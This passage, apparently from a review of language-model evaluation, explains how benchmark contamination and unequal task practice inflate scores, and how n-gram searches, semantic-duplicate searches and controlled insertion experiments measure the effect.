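| MMLU | Cloze | Not significant | |
| MMLU | Pick a letter | 7 points | 0.5 points |

A model that had memorised the questions should have an advantage in either format. The newer models had an advantage only when they had to pick a letter, so on these three benchmarks they were mostly better at multiple choice and did not know more. GSM8K is not multiple choice, so the only evidence there is the result from giving the models equal practice.

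Pretraining computation still predicted the scores very closely after this much fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning did not simply bring all models to the same level. A better objection is that practice can be useful. Picking letters has little use outside exams, but someone who needs word problems solved is better off with a model that has practised them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not call the practice cheating. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage and the organisers responded by letting everyone train that way. The results do undermine the inference that a higher score means a better method of building models. By their measure, progress since November 2023 in the MMLU score attainable with a given amount of computation was about six times smaller after the correction. The newer models' remaining advantage is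 that many reach the same score with far fewer parameters, so they need less computation to run.

After the correction, smaller models also showed emergence, the pattern in which models score no better than guessing up to some size and then improve sharply. Before any practice, older models rose above guessing on MMLU at about 10²² pretraining operations, roughly the amount used to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice examples, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the amount for a model with 410 million parameters. The smaller models evidently had some of the knowledge but could not show it in MMLU's format without practice. FLAN's small models got worse with fine-tuning, but they had practised tasks other than the ones on the test.

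### Rankings after equal practice

Hardt had also warned that unequal practice makes model rankings unreliable. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks by fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's training data before testing it. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau between pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 with fine-tuning. This means that if one benchmark ranks model A above model B, the chance that another ranks them the same way rose from about 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

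After the models had the same amount of training on the tasks, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Much of a model's apparent strength on a particular benchmark may therefore come from its training data. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method for choosing a model to adapt further, but they still consider the direct score useful for a model that people will use as it is.

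Many benchmarks lack suitable material for giving models equal practice. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that the choice of fine-tuning data could change one model's score on a set of 500 competition problems by more than 16 points. They instead used reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself. The model first practises on a single problem with a known answer. It then attempts each remaining problem many times and is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer, so this step doesn't use the correct answers.

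Wang and Heckel applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and several versions of it that other teams had trained further for reasoning. In the published results, those versions beat the original by 27 points on average. After all the models had the same practice, the lead almost vanished. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the worked solutions of a much stronger model, stayed ahead.

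They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity rather than better reasoning. But reinforcement learning on the test problems is itself training in mathematics, much like the training the other teams used, so the original model may have caught up by learning what their models learned. It did about equally well on problems left out of its training, which rules out memorised answers but fits both explanations. The published scores also come from different papers, which may have used different test conditions.

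### Reinforcement learning on some environments and not others

Reinforcement learning now raises the same question that FLAN raised about instruction tuning, but with environments instead of datasets. An environment supplies problems and checks the answers. For example, an environment might generate lists of numbers, give them to the model to sort, and compare its answers with the output of a sorting program.

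Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Larger models learned more from the same number of problems, though the benefit of size levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. Scores rose steadily on mathematics benchmarks outside the training set, from grade-school to competition problems. They barely rose on programming and science questions, and the larger models got worse on logic puzzles.

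The 72-billion-parameter model did not transfer more of its mathematical ability to logic than the smaller models did, which suggests that size alone does not close the gap between trained and untrained tasks. The decline itself is less certain because the test had only 200 puzzles, giving each score a 95% margin of error of up to about 7 points.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, built 400 environments by hand, including Sudoku, sorting, integration and programming contest problems. Each environment makes its problems harder once the model solves 90% of the hardest current ones. They held out 50 environments and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. For all four models, accuracy on the held-out environments rose with the number of training environments. A single environment can already generate unlimited problems,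 so the improvement came from the variety of environments rather than the number of problems, as it had for the linear rules of Raventós and colleagues.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks also improved. One 1.5-billion-parameter model had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.4 points, while continuing the old training raised it by 0.5 points and used over three times as much computation.

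The split was less strict than FLAN's. Zeng and colleagues chose the 50 held-out environments at random, so a held-out puzzle may closely resemble some of the 256 training environments, whereas Wei and colleagues removed whole clusters of tasks. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of size, because three of the models have 1.5 billion parameters, one has 7 billion, and they had received different training beforehand. Tan and colleagues varied size but trained only on mathematics. Testing the effect of size directly would require models of many sizes, each trained on few and on many kinds of environment.

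It is becoming hard to say which tasks would count as held out for current commercial-scale models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a single stage of reinforcement learning that covers terminal use, office work, software engineering, search, mathematics, science, safety, chat and several other areas. Few common benchmarks test a kind of task missing from that list. NVIDIA also varied the software through which the model acts, to keep it from overfitting to one design.

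Checks for overlap mostly look for matching problems, not for training on similar tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, using exact matches, near-duplicates and similarity of meaning. This can show that a particular test problem is absent from the training tasks. But a model trained on hundreds of terminal tasks has still practised for Terminal-Bench, one of the benchmarks on the list, even if no problem matches.

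## Searches of training data for benchmark questions

Anyone with a model's training data can search it for test questions. A search for a question's exact text would miss a copy with one altered comma, so most developers look for shorter runs of *n* consecutive words, called n-grams. These searches reliably find long copies, but they also flag harmless texts and miss paraphrases.

### Matching runs of words

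The question about Janet's ducks, in the shortened form given earlier, can serve as an example. An n-gram search takes four steps:

1. The program removes capitals and punctuation. The question becomes "janets ducks lay 16 eggs a day she eats three bakes with four and sells the rest at 2 each how much does she make a day", which has 27 words.
2. It cuts the text into overlapping runs. With *n* = 8, the first run is "janets ducks lay 16 eggs a day she", and the next starts one word later. This gives 20 runs.
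3. It stores the runs in an index, cuts up every training document in the same way and notes which runs occur in both.
4. It applies a threshold. Under the strictest rule, a single shared run is enough to flag the question. Other rules require a certain share of its words or runs to match.

The choice of *n* and of the threshold can determine whether a question counts as contaminated. Suppose a forum post quotes only the 12 words from "ducks" to "four". A search for 13-word runs finds nothing. A search for 8-word runs finds five of the question's 20 runs, which cover 12 of its 27 words, so the question is 25% contaminated by runs or 44% by words.

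The training data might contain a different problem: "Rosa bakes eight trays of 12 rolls, burns a quarter of them and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make a day?" Its last 14 words match those of the duck question, so even the 13-word rule flags it, although the calculation and the answer ($144) are different. Very short questions also cause false matches. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) audited a code-search benchmark and found 46 exact matches between test and training questions in one part of it. All 46 were generic titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array".

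A paraphrase has the opposite effect. The question could be reworded as "Of the 16 eggs Janet collects daily, three go on her plate and four into muffins. If the others fetch $2 apiece, what are her daily earnings?" The longest run of words this shares with the original is "16 eggs", and a search loose enough to catch it would also flag many other texts about eggs.

### GPT-3 and the clean subset

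Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, popularised this kind of search with OpenAI's GPT-3. Before training, they tried to delete every 13-word sequence that the training data shared with a test set, along with a 200-character window around it. They kept sequences that matched more than ten documents, since most of these were legal boilerplate or common phrases. But a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and the team discovered it only when retraining the model would have cost too much.

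They therefore estimated how much the remaining overlap had changed the scores. They counted a test item as clean if it shared no *n*-gram with the training data, with *n* between 8 and 13 for most benchmarks. They then compared GPT-3's score on the clean items with its score on all items.

| Benchmark | Items flagged | Score on all items | Score on clean items | What the team found in the training data |
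|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 29% | 82.3 | 79.3 | Some web pages that the question writers had used |
| Winograd (pronoun puzzles) | 60% | 88.6 | 86.2 | 132 of the 273 puzzles, in another format |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 43% | 86.4 | 86.0 | Substantial real overlap |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 93% | 36.5 | 29.5 | The passages, but not the questions or answers |
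| QuAC (questions about a passage) | 99% | 44.3 | 54.1 | The passages, but not the questions or answers |

The difference between the two scores equals the flagged share times the gap between flagged and clean items. On PIQA, GPT-3 scored 89.9 on the flagged items, so the difference is 29% of 10.6 points, or about 3. As in the invented cases earlier, easier flagged items would produce such a difference even if exposure had no effect. Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged PIQA items were easier, because a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. The QuAC comparison is nearly useless, since only 38 of its 7,353 items were clean.

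On most benchmarks, the score on the clean subset was close to the score on the full benchmark. Brown and colleagues concluded that either their search had flagged far too much or contamination had little effect. The search may also have missed some questions that the model had seen in training. Missed questions stay in the clean subset and raise its score, whereas false matches only make the subset smaller and perhaps less typical. If the model had seen only paraphrases, which the search could miss, the two scores could be identical however much contamination had inflated them.

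Later developers used the same approach with different rules. For GPT-4, OpenAI checked three random 50-character strings from each question. Google's PaLM team counted a question as contaminated if over 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the training data, and Meta's Llama 2 team allowed up to four mismatched tokens within a match. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes filtering by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct n-grams that two documents share divided by the number of distinct n-grams in the two combined. Because the rules differ, a figure such as "8% contaminated" means little unless the rule is also given.

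Retraining on cleaned data avoids comparing scores on different test items. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), a study of ways to select training text, deleted the 0.13% of rows that shared a 13-word run with a benchmark and retrained 1.34-billion-parameter models from scratch. The paper's selection method still had an advantage, so copied test items could not explain it.

### Choosing a rule by its effect on scores

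Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, propose a method called ConTAM for choosing among the rules. They reason that a good overlap measure should flag the items on which exposure helps the model. They compute the estimated performance gain, which is the full score minus the clean score, at every possible threshold and pick the threshold where this gain is largest relative to its standard error.

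One study compared four measures of the overlap between benchmark questions and training data, using 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from Meta's Llama 1 family and three from the open Pythia family. Three of the measures add up all the matches in a question, while the fourth, which was new, counts only the longest match. Adding up matches can give a high score to a question made up of stock phrases, such as "to make every square inch of the", that come from unrelated documents.

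The longest match worked best overall. It detected a statistically significant gain in 54 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other measures, and was the only measure to detect any on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP. Runs of eight tokens worked better than longer ones. On PIQA, 68% of the items had some match with *n* = 8 but only 34% with *n* = 10, and the largest Llama model did better on the items matched only with *n* = 8. Ignoring runs that occurred only once in the training data also hid real effects.

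With these settings, the estimated gains for the largest Llama model were 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 on HumanEval. They were at least 10 points on MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers had underestimated the effect of contamination because their searches missed too much of it.

Larger models benefited more on about half of the combinations, while smaller models gained more on benchmarks where the large ones already did well, such as TriviaQA. One GSM8K question asks how many wheels will be left after Henry assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The closest text in the Llama training data contains "cars and 73 motorcycles" with a different number of cars. The two larger Llama models answered correctly and the two smaller ones did not. This is weak evidence that the larger models benefited more from the similar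 text, because it is only one question and larger models solve more problems anyway.

The estimates are probably too high in some cases, because choosing the measure and threshold that show the largest effect favours rules that happen to flag easy questions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this risk when there is no prior reason to think a measure captures contamination. Their evidence is correlational, because they did not retrain any model without the flagged text. ConTAM cannot identify contamination that has no effect, or measure an effect when nearly every item is flagged. All four measures compare wording, so questions that appear in the training data only as paraphrases remain in the clean subset.

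### Searching by meaning

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and around 0 if the texts are unrelated. This can match the two versions of the duck problem, but it can also match different problems about selling eggs, so someone still has to judge whether each close match is a duplicate.

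Spiesberger and colleagues applied this method to Olmo 3's training data. They embedded a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from the later training of the Instruct model, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test item, they retrieved the most similar texts from each of five datasets. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to identify which texts were semantic duplicates of the item, and a stronger Gemini model to check those matches.

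Every item in MBPP had at least one semantic duplicate among its 100 closest matches per dataset. So did 76% of the CodeForces problems. The duplicates took several forms:

- One MBPP task asks for the volume of a sphere, and the pretraining data contain a C++ function that computes it. The function has a bug (C++ rounds 4/3 down to 1), but the judge compares tasks and ignores solutions.
- Another asks for a dictionary sorted by value. The match is a line of Python under a comment in Chinese.
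- A third asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string. The match asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the same algorithm solves both.

The third form, a different problem with the same algorithm, made up 63% of the classified duplicates for CodeForces and 43% of those for MBPP. Near-verbatim copies made up 15% for CodeForces and 2% for MBPP.

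Spiesberger and colleagues describe their shares as lower bounds, since they searched only a sample of the pretraining data and looked only at the closest matches. But the shares may also be too high, because an item counts as duplicated if just one of several hundred candidates passes. With a 1% chance of a false positive for each pair, 100 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false duplicate 63% of the time. This hardly matters for MBPP, where about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates, but it could matter for CodeForces, where a typical problem had only a few duplicates. The second judge also used a looser standard than the study's main definition. It accepted a text that supplied the insight for "a major part" of the test problem, even if learning to solve one would not be enough to solve the other.

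The 100% figure for MBPP is also less alarming than it seems, because any large collection of code will contain a function for the volume of a sphere, and most programmers will have seen one. MBPP therefore cannot measure how a model handles unfamiliar programming tasks, whatever filter the developer uses.

Ordinary filters caught few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the published filtering procedures for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, and added several standard baselines. The best single method caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and all the methods combined caught 11% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. These figures somewhat understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already filtered the data and removed some of the duplicates such methods can find.

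### Training on semantic duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues also repeated their fine-tuning experiment with semantic duplicates instead of exact copies. They again tested Olmo 3 on the original items in both halves and on a related benchmark. For MuSR, they kept the logical outline of each murder mystery and generated a new story. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, and for MBPP, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write new solutions.

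| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Duplicated half | Held-out half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | | 66% | 28% (detective puzzles) |
| | Exact copies | 88% | 87% | 28% |
| | New stories, same outline | 86% | 86% | 29% |
| ZebraLogic | None | | 37% | 50% (ARC, science questions) |
| | Exact copies | 48% | 43% | 50% |
| | Reworded puzzles | 39% | 36% | 49% |
| MBPP | None | | 46% | 55% (HumanEval) |
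| | Exact copies | 63% | 49% | 49% |
| | New solutions | 55% | 54% | 67% |

(The scores without fine-tuning are for the whole benchmark.)

On both halves of MuSR, new stories helped as much as exact copies. On ZebraLogic, rewording alone had little effect, but rewording, shuffling the clues and changing the categories together lowered accuracy to 28%. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already been exposed to many of the "held-out" puzzles.

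MBPP is the exception to shallow generalisation. Training on new solutions raised scores on both halves of MBPP by 7 to 9 points, and on HumanEval by 12. HumanEval also consists of short Python tasks, and its small size gives its scores a standard error of almost 4 points. The new solutions were varied, tested and commented line by line, so the model may simply have become better at Python.

As a control, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate texts most similar to the test items. This changed MuSR and MBPP scores by less than 3 points and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 23%. Training on the same topic was therefore not enough to produce the gains.

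The researchers also tested a more realistic number of duplicates. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for MBPP were duplicates, or about four duplicates of a given item per 10,000 training texts. They therefore trained Olmo 3 and two Qwen models on 9,500 ordinary examples and 500 rewritten MuSR mysteries, with four versions of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, all three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on held-out mysteries than counterparts trained without the rewritten mysteries. For Olmo 3, this was partly because the counterpart got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

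The amount of contamination per item is realistic for a benchmark like MBPP, but the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR, and 5% of the fine-tuning data is a large share for one benchmark. The pattern of scores may matter more than their size. After training on exact copies, Qwen3 scored 99% on the items it had trained on and 66% on the others. After training on rewritten copies, it scored 74% and 69%, so the gap between seen and unseen items nearly disappeared.

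### What developers report

Some developers of open models now publish counts of the training samples they removed for matching benchmark questions. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA compared its post-training data with 30 benchmarks, using two similarity measures to shortlist pairs and a language model to judge them. It removed 20,671 samples, or 0.09% of the data. These samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions across 22 of the benchmarks, or 6% of all the questions, which is the percentage that bears on scores. *FLUX* (2026) reports a contamination rate of about four documents per million and calls it negligible, though those documents overlapped with 322 items from MMLU.

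Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also report clean-subset scores in *IronLLM* for their 654-million-parameter model, which runs on devices such as robots. They searched the pretraining data for five-word runs shared with benchmark items, giving more weight to rare runs, and searched the fine-tuning data for text with similar meanings. A language model and then a person checked the close matches. Removing the flagged items lowered the GSM8K score from 78.6 to 76.9, raised the MBPP score from 45.0 to 47.3, and changed the other six scores by at most a point. They conclude that contamination had limited impact. They do not report how many items they removed, so a small difference could mean a small effect on many items or a large effect on a few. They also did not search the pretraining data by meaning, so benchmark items paraphrased there would remain in the clean subset.

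*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, says that its search for eight-token runs will not find paraphrased or translated items. Developers who translate the training data themselves can partly address the translation problem by removing benchmark matches first, as *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a dataset in 36 languages, did with its English documents. Some sources can also be far more contaminated than others. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), filtering removed 17% of one multilingual instruction set and less than 2% of each of the others listed with it.

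### When the training data are closed

Developers of closed models publish less, and outsiders cannot repeat their searches. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the procedures disclosed for nine model releases, including GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Every method described in any detail compares wording, and those with a stated length compare runs of 10 to 20 words or tokens. The Gemini 2.5 report mentions a semantic check without explaining it.

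If a developer says that it removed all 13-word matches with a benchmark, an outsider can reasonably infer that long verbatim copies are rare in the data it searched. The statement does not cover rewordings, benchmarks missing from the developer's list or stages of training it did not check. Training data can also overlap with a benchmark published after the data was collected. PIQA's test set came out after OpenAI had collected GPT-3's training data, but that data included some of the web pages the questions were based on.

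Open data provide indirect evidence about closed data. If a common programming task has duplicates in a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining text, a larger collection from the same internet almost certainly contains duplicates of it too. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed collections to contain more duplicates because they are larger and include more deliberately reworded text, but the rate could differ in either direction. They also warn against treating Olmo 3 as unusually contaminated just because its data can be inspected.

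## Experiments that add test questions to the training data

Searching training data for test questions does not show how much exposure to them changed a model's score. Researchers can measure this by adding test questions to a model's training data and comparing its score with that of a model trained without them. In an early controlled experiment of this kind, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, measured separately whether a model had memorised an answer and whether memorising it raised the model's test score.

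### Memorising an answer and exploiting the memory

Magar and Schwartz used BERT, a type of language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained it on Wikipedia text mixed with examples from SST-5, a set of film-review sentences rated on a five-point scale. The mixture included 1,000 test sentences with their ratings and left out another 1,000. They then took two measurements:

- Memorisation: they hid the ratings and had the model fill them in. The measure is its accuracy on the seen sentences minus its accuracy on the unseen ones.
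- Exploitation: they fine-tuned the model to rate reviews, as someone using BERT normally would, and took the same difference again.

With 200 copies of the examples in 60 million tokens of Wikipedia text, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation less than one. The model could still fill in some of the ratings it had seen, but this no longer helped the fine-tuned version. When memorisation was 10 points or less, there was generally no exploitation.

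The opposite mismatch occurred when the examples came in the first third of training. Exploitation was then higher than memorisation, so the fill-in test must have missed part of what the model had stored. A model's ability to recite an answer is therefore an unreliable guide to how much exposure changed its score.

### What leaks, and how often

Test questions can leak into training data with or without their answers. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They added only the test texts to some training sets, and the texts with the test prompts and answers to others. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, one copy of the texts raised the score from 9.1 to 9.8, while one copy with answers raised it to 11.5. The pattern was similar for summarizing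 news articles. On MMLU, every version scored about 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so that benchmark was too hard for these models to show much of an effect.

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) found a sharper contrast in machine translation. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, then branched off from these clean runs to train contaminated versions. They took the test sentences from the 2023 round of WMT, an annual translation competition, and removed the roughly 10% that the training data already contained. Adding the sentences together with their translations raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a 100-point scale. Adding only the sentences or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects.

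Training on sentence pairs can also improve a model's translation in general, so the gain might have been real. Kocyigit and colleagues checked this with sentences from the 2024 competition, which the model had not seen. The average gain was up to 26 points larger on the 2023 sentences, so most of the gain on those sentences was inflation. The leaked pairs had no measurable effect for languages almost absent from the rest of the training data, such as Wolof and Yoruba, which suggests that a model needs some ability in a language before it can use a leaked translation.

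Adding more copies of the test questions usually has a larger effect. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, however, scores on several benchmarks rose until about ten copies and then fell, and at 20 copies some were below the clean model's score. Kocyigit and colleagues saw a similar peak for some language pairs but not for most.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found that models' advantage on test questions they had seen in training kept growing up to 144 copies. They trained models from scratch on web text with questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, inserted at random, and held out another 10,000 questions. They first removed near-duplicates, because all seven benchmarks contained questions that closely resembled others or gave away their answers. After 7 billion tokens of training, a 350-million-parameter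 model scored 11 points higher on questions it had seen four times than on unseen ones. The advantage was 25 points after 12 copies and 51 points after 144. In preliminary runs, a single copy often made a difference of only one or two points, too little to measure reliably.

### Forgetting

Bordt and colleagues mainly found that training on other text can undo the effect. They measure training length in multiples of the Chinchilla amount, about 20 tokens per parameter, which an influential study found to be the most efficient use of a fixed amount of computation. Developers now often train on far more. Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times that amount.

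Including 12 copies of a question in the training data raised a 124-million-parameter model's score by 18 points when the model was trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of data, but had no detectable effect at 15 times that amount. In another run, the researchers inserted the questions only between the first and second multiples of the Chinchilla amount. By the seventh multiple, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. The advantage disappeared only when the later text was new. When the researchers instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, the model continued to predict the seen questions better than the unseen ones.

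They then repeated the test on a larger model, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. They inserted four copies of four benchmarks into the training data of a partly trained version, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. A gain of about 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA, and there was no significant difference on the other two.

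Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine step that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every update. The contribution of an early update shrinks along with them. After *T* further updates, the fraction that remains is

(1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ),

where γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and λ is the strength of the decay. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, one update removes only 0.003% of the contribution, but 100,000 updates leave just 5% of it.

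The 124-million-parameter model always forgot faster than this formula predicts, so Bordt and colleagues used the formula as a cautious estimate for models too large for them to train. It suggests that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had forgotten the data from the first 40% of its run, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. But the formula covers only an update's direct contribution, and an early update also affects all later training. The estimate also gives little reassurance about a question that appears throughout a web corpus, because the model will see some copies late in training.

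### The timing of exposure

The results differ on whether early or late exposure has the larger effect. Magar and Schwartz found up to 17 points of exploitation when the test examples came early in training and none when they came at the end. In the translation experiment, the score rose by as much as 60 BLEU points right after exposure, but the gain then faded, so late exposure affected the finished model more than early exposure did.

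The learning rate may account for much of this. It normally falls during training, so an early example changes the weights more than a late one, but more text follows that can overwrite the change. The BERT models had little text left to overwrite what they had learned, whereas the translation models went through up to 100,000 more updates. When Magar and Schwartz held the learning rate constant, late exposure had more effect than it did with a falling rate.

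Kocyigit et al. and Bordt et al. both found the largest lasting effect when copies of the test questions were spread through the whole of training. Developers shuffle their data, so leaked questions in ordinary web text would be spread this way. Questions that leak into midtraining or fine-tuning are a separate danger, because little new text follows to dilute them.

### Up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test

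A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly with only a slight preference for the right option, but on the test that Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, it has to write out a solution. They trained models with 34, 62, 93, 153 and 344 million parameters on educational web pages and 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Each copy contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, about 1.4 million tokens. Every model received 20 tokens per parameter in total, so adding copies left less room for web pages. A hundred copies made up about a fifth of the smallest model's training data and 2% of the largest model's.

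Bordt and colleagues saved computation by repeating some questions more often than others within one training run. Schaeffer and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of copies, which gave them tighter control but limited them to smaller models. They also found and fixed a bug in a widely used scoring program, which had marked about 30% of MATH's reference solutions as wrong.

Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test problems scored about the same as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. The researchers then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems, one with new wording and the same numbers, the other with the same wording and new numbers. The highest score on either version was 0.04%, or two problems in 5,000, from a model trained on no copies.

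The models failed on reworded problems even though the memorised answers would still have been correct. Evidently, they could retrieve a solution only from the exact text of its problem. They also had almost no mathematical ability to begin with, so the extra practice had little to build on.

### The claim about irreducible error

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that a single copy of the test can be worth more than an infinite amount of computation. The argument concerns loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Loss on a test usually falls with the amount of training computation *C* along a curve of the form

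loss = *E* + *C*₀ × *C*^(−α).

As computation grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches *E*, the irreducible error. For the clean models, the fitted *E* on the MATH test was 3.594, which corresponds to a typical probability of 2.7% for the correct next token. Almost all the models trained with one copy of the test had a lower loss than that, so according to this fit, no amount of computation spent on the clean data could have matched them. With 316 copies, *E* fell to 0.035, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 97%.

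The claim assumes that a curve fitted to five small models continues indefinitely. A loss floor of 3.594 can't be a property of mathematical text in general, since a model that solves competition problems must give correct tokens a far higher probability than 2.7%. At best, it describes what models of this design can learn from this collection of web pages. The result also applies only to loss, and one copy hardly changed the test score. Schaeffer and colleagues note a possible conflict with Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts, who argued in 2024 that verbatim memorisation from a single exposure is an illusion.

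### Later training, temperature and solution length

Fresh text diluted the effect of contamination here too. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained models on up to 16 times the Chinchilla amount of text, the clean models' loss on the MATH test fell, as expected, but the heavily contaminated models' loss rose. Extra text became harmful at 32 copies of the test for the 34-million-parameter model but at only one copy for the 93-million-parameter model, presumably because the larger model had gained more from that copy and extra text could undo more of the gain.

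Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test problems and raised it for models that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, which were new to all the models, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were therefore learning some mathematics while forgetting the solutions they had memorised. If a model's test score falls after fine-tuning, the effect of earlier contamination may be wearing off.

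To recite a solution, a model must produce a long run of correct tokens. If it gives each one a probability of 99% and picks tokens according to their probabilities, it reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. A setting called temperature controls how often the model departs from its most likely token. At a temperature of zero, it always picks a token that has a 99% probability. Scores stayed stable up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from zero to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. The largest model with 316 copies lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and almost all of it on solutions of 400.

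A memorised solution also becomes easier to continue as it goes on, because the model has more text to recognise it by. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this by fitting the loss at token *t* as *E* + *A* × *t*^(−α), where *E* is now the part of the loss that remains however much of the solution the model has already seen. There are three cases:

- If *E* is above zero, the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length.
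- If *E* is close to zero and α is at most 1, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero.
- If *E* is close to zero and α is above 1, the risk of a slip shrinks so fast that the model has a fixed chance of completing a solution of any length.

In this approximation, raising the temperature has the same effect as lowering α, so a model that reproduces long solutions perfectly at a low temperature can fail to reproduce them at a higher one.

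### Answers that no model could work out

For *LeakScale*, Singh designed questions that a model cannot answer by reasoning. A simplified question might describe a Python function that selects all records with a value of at least *X*, where *X* is 3, 5, 7 or 9. The question also contains a unique code, and a private list assigns one of the four values to that code. A model that has not seen the list can only guess and will be right 25% of the time. Any reliable improvement must therefore come from exposure rather than better programming.

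Singh made 2,048 of these questions, half about Python and half about the database language SQL. The model only chooses one of four values, and a program inserts it into prepared code. Before the experiment, Singh ran the code with each value on hidden data and kept only questions for which one value was always right and each of the others failed at least a quarter of the time.

Singh used Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model and language, Singh trained the two add-ons described earlier, called adapters, on the answers to different halves of the questions. Each answer appeared 32 times in each of two formats, and both adapters also trained on the same unrelated material. Comparing each question's score from the adapter trained on its answer with its score from the other adapter cancels out differences in difficulty between questions. The table shows the results in percentages and percentage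 points.

| Model | Language | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Gain | Gain after paraphrase | Gain after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.83 | 28.05 | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.01 | 35.67 | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

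For the last column, Singh renamed the tables, columns or data fields in the question, for example changing "value" to "metric". All twelve gains are statistically distinguishable from zero.

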